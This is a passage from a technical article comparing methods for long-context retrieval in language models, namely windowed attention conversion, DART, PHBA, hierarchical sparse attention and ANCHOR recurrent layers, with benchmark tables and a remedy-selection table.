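| Full-attention generation | 14.2 | 11.8 | 0.2 |
| The same, with the first 100 tokens always visible | 17.8 | 50.0 | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning, windows throughout | 23.8 | 18.8 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning and full-attention generation | 42.0 | 57.9 | 0.4 |
| The same, with full attention in every second layer | 58.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 |

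Full-attention generation helped little by itself because the model had never learned to use keys and values computed with windowed attention. It helped much more when combined with either keeping the first tokens visible, which preserves the attention sinks, or fine-tuning, which adapts the model to the windows.

Reasoning helps because it gives the model more chances to retrieve distant information. The model computes its first output token at the last prompt token, which can still attend only to tokens within the window, so a model that answers immediately may commit to an answer before it can access the distant text. A model that reasons first generates many tokens with access to the full context before it answers.

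The fine-tuning trained only small additions to the query, key and value matrices, using roughly 16,000 long examples, and took about 12 hours on eight GPUs. For the reasoning model, the researchers used correct answers that the original model had written with full attention, to avoid damaging its style of reasoning.

RULER accuracy stayed low until some layers also used full attention while reading the prompt, and it depended heavily on which layers did. After fine-tuning, the reasoning model scored 74.0% with full attention in the odd-numbered layers and 8.0% with full attention in the even-numbered ones. Yu and colleagues infer that retrieval is concentrated in particular layers. A fixed ratio of full-attention layers therefore transfers poorly to a model trained without one.

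This approach saves computation on the prompt, but it still needs the whole KV cache because a generated token may attend to any part of the text. Yu and colleagues report that fine-tuned models ran almost twice as fast and kept nearly 90% of their original accuracy with either full-attention generation or full attention in half the layers. On the chat test, the reasoning model kept 79–87% of its accuracy in these setups. The speed test used prompts of 128,000 tokens and answers of only 512. With answers of 2,000 tokens, generation took over 95% of the time for a single request, so long reasoning removes most of the method's speed advantage even though it improves accuracy.

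### Attending over saved states

Mamba-2 software already processes text in chunks. It computes what each chunk contributes to the recurrent state, adds this to the running state and discards it. DART, which Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, propose, saves each contribution as a separate matrix D_c. The current token t supplies three vectors, q_t, e_t and r_t, which DART uses to score each saved matrix and read a value from it:

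score = q_t·(D_c e_t) / √N, value = r_t D_c

Here N is the key dimension of the state. A softmax turns the scores into weights over the chunks, and DART adds the weighted sum of the values to Mamba-2's usual output. Associations from different chunks no longer interfere with one another in storage, but associations within the same chunk still do.

Storage grows with the number of chunks. If each value vector has P entries, the matrix saved for a chunk of S tokens holds N × P numbers, while a KV cache of the same width holds 2P × S numbers for those tokens. The saved matrix therefore takes N/(2S) as much storage as the cache, or 25% for N = 128 and S = 256.

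The table below compares Mamba-2, with 780 million parameters, and DART, with 795 million, both trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracies are in percent, and the last column shows DART's results with smaller chunks at test time.

| Test | Mamba-2 | DART, 256-token chunks | DART, 64-token chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.19 | 9.20 | – |
| FDA | 17.2 | 28.9 | 41.4 |
| One needle in essays, 2,048 tokens | 24.6 | 70.0 | 90.6 |
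| One needle in essays, 4,096 tokens | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Perplexity does not reflect the improvement in retrieval. Smaller chunks improved retrieval further, presumably because fewer associations share each matrix. But with 64-token chunks the ratio N/(2S) is 100%, so the saved states take as much space as the cache they were meant to replace. At 4,096 tokens, neither model could find needles placed in essays.

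When Qian and colleagues switched off the saved states in the trained DART model, its FDA score fell to 3.0%, well below the ordinary Mamba-2's. The running state had apparently learned less about retrieval because the saved states could do it, much as recurrent layers learn less about retrieval in hybrids with full attention.

### Selecting blocks of old text

PHBA keeps the original tokens and attends to a small selection of them. In the main version that Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PHBA*, tested, blocks have 128 tokens, so a text of 8,192 tokens has 64 blocks. For the last token, selection works like this:

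1. Average the keys in each of the 63 earlier blocks.
2. Take the dot product of the current query with each average, and keep the seven blocks with the highest scores.
3. Attend to every token in those seven blocks and in the current one, 1,024 tokens altogether.
4. In the same softmax, attend to a prefix state for each of the eight blocks. This is a set of 128 key-value pairs that summarises everything before the block.

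Averaging the keys in a block can hide a single relevant key. Suppose one key in a 128-token block has a dot product of 12 with the query and the other 127 have 0. The block scores 12/128, or 0.09, and ranks below a block whose keys all have a dot product of 0.2, even though full attention would have given the relevant key almost all the weight. With 32-token blocks, the relevant key's block would score 0.38 and rank higher.

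Experiments on models with 760 million parameters support this. When Li and colleagues kept the number of selected tokens constant, average accuracy on RULER's needle tasks at 8K tokens rose from 10.8% with 512-token blocks to 21.4% with 128-token blocks and 28.9% with 64-token blocks. Smaller blocks made the model slower, since it had more of them to process.

With 1.3 billion parameters and a training length of 8K, PHBA averaged 62.6% on the needle tasks at 4K and 29.5% at 8K. Full attention did better, averaging 67.0% and 44.5%. MoBA, which also selects blocks but has no prefix states, did worse, averaging 39.3% and 23.6%. For longer texts, the paper averages only the five tasks with several keys, values or queries. On those, PHBA scored 14.6% at 8K, 11.4% at 16K and 2.8% at 64K, while full attention scored zero beyond its training length.

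PHBA saves computation but uses more memory. It keeps every token's key and value, and the prefix state of each 128-token block adds another 128 pairs, so the total is about twice the size of an ordinary KV cache.

The models that Leng and colleagues compared with Mamba-2 use hierarchical sparse attention, which replaces the average with a learned summary. A small encoder reads each 64-token chunk and produces one vector for it. Each new token compares its query with these vectors and selects eight chunks, so it attends to 512 old tokens however long the text is. The weights of the selected chunks, ranked from the highest score s_1 downwards, are

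w_k = σ(s_k) × Π_(j<k) (1 − σ(s_j))

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). If the top three scores are 2, 0 and −1, the weights are 0.88, 0.06 and 0.02. A needle in the second chunk would have little influence even though the model had selected its chunk. At 8 million tokens, most versions of the model still had the right chunk among their eight, but the better ones ranked it higher and were more likely to answer correctly.

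The best version, with about 240 million parameters and a training length of 4K, had these average scores on three RULER tasks, compared with a version that used averages in place of the encoder:

| Text length | With encoder | Without encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 87.9 | 78.1 |
| 128K | 85.7 | 73.0 |
| 1M | 85.8 | 63.4 |
| 32M | 79.8 | 39.0 |

Selecting more chunks helped at moderate lengths but hurt at extreme ones. A model that selected 64 chunks scored 92.7% at 128K but 69.7% at 32M. Leng and colleagues suggest that strict selection during training forces the model to distinguish chunks more precisely.

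These scores are far better than PHBA's beyond the training length, but the two aren't directly comparable because Leng and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the three tasks, while Li and colleagues did no further training. Storage also grows with the length of the text under hierarchical sparse attention. A text of 32 million tokens has about 500,000 chunks, and the model must keep every chunk's keys and values, although its upper layers share a single store.

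### Keeping recurrent states in a few layers

When memory must stay bounded, a model can combine windows with recurrent states, and not every layer seems to need a state. In *ANCHOR*, William, Li and colleagues (2026) converted Llama-3.1-8B into a model whose 32 layers each had a 512-token window and a recurrent state. The state was a small neural network whose weights changed as the model read, a method called test-time training.

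They first removed either the window or the state from one layer at a time and measured the loss on associative recall at 32,000 tokens. The windows contributed at every depth. The states mattered almost only in the first two layers and the last four, which the researchers call anchor layers. They then switched off whole groups of states, leaving all the windows on, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

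| Model | Perplexity | Memory for states |
|---|---|---|
| Original, full attention | 7.36 | – |
| All 32 states on | 10.19 | 201.3 MB |
| 26 interior states off | 10.01 | 37.7 MB |
| 6 anchor states off | 487.56 | 163.6 MB |

Neither change in perplexity measures recall. Perplexity could have stayed near 10 even if the 26 interior states had held many distant facts, and losing distant facts could hardly raise it 48-fold. It more likely jumped to 487.56 because the other layers had come to depend on the anchor states' output, much as trained transformers depend on attention sinks.

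The recall tests are better evidence. On three tasks that require finding information in documents, Llama averaged 29.6% with windows only and 75.6% with full attention. In William and colleagues' final design, the anchor layers share two states, which each layer reads through its own learned matrix. Removing the interior states from this design changed average recall from 40.6% to 41.6% in Llama and from 36.8% to 35.5% in Mistral-7B. The interior states do seem dispensable for recall after training, but without them the loss oscillated during training.

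The two shared states take 12.6 MB, and the windows add 64 MiB at the cache size calculated earlier for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither figure grows with the length of the text, but recall remains far below that of full attention.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

The retrieval tests and controls described earlier show which row of this table applies. More than one row may apply, and it makes sense to first try the remedies that leave memory unchanged. But a fixed-size memory cannot hold an unlimited number of unrelated facts, so the remedies for a full state either enlarge it or let storage grow.

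| What the tests show | What to try | Memory | Other costs and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the training length, the model loses even recent facts | State Passing or longer training sequences | Fixed | More training; old facts may still be lost |
| A recurrent model recalls far fewer facts than its state could hold | Fine-tuning on retrieval or copying | Fixed | Can weaken ordinary predictions |
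| Accuracy is much higher when the question comes first | Put the question first, or repeat the input | Fixed | Up to twice the reading time; two copies must fit within the usable length |
| Accuracy drops at the edge of a window, and memory must stay bounded | Add recurrent states, perhaps in only a few layers | Fixed, but larger | Training; recall stays below full attention |
| A full-attention model fails after conversion to windows | Full-attention generation, light fine-tuning and full attention in selected layers | Grows | Little speed gain when answers are long |
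| The facts exceed the capacity of the state | A larger state | Fixed, but larger | More computation per token; a longer text can fill it again |
| The same, and memory may grow | DART or added full-attention layers | Grows; 25% of a matched KV cache for DART with 256-token chunks | New training; DART failed on essays of 4,096 tokens |
| Facts lie millions of tokens back | Hierarchical sparse attention | Grows | New training; evidence mainly from small models fine-tuned on the test tasks |
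| Block selection misses the fact | Smaller blocks or learned summaries | Grows | More blocks to compare, or an added encoder |
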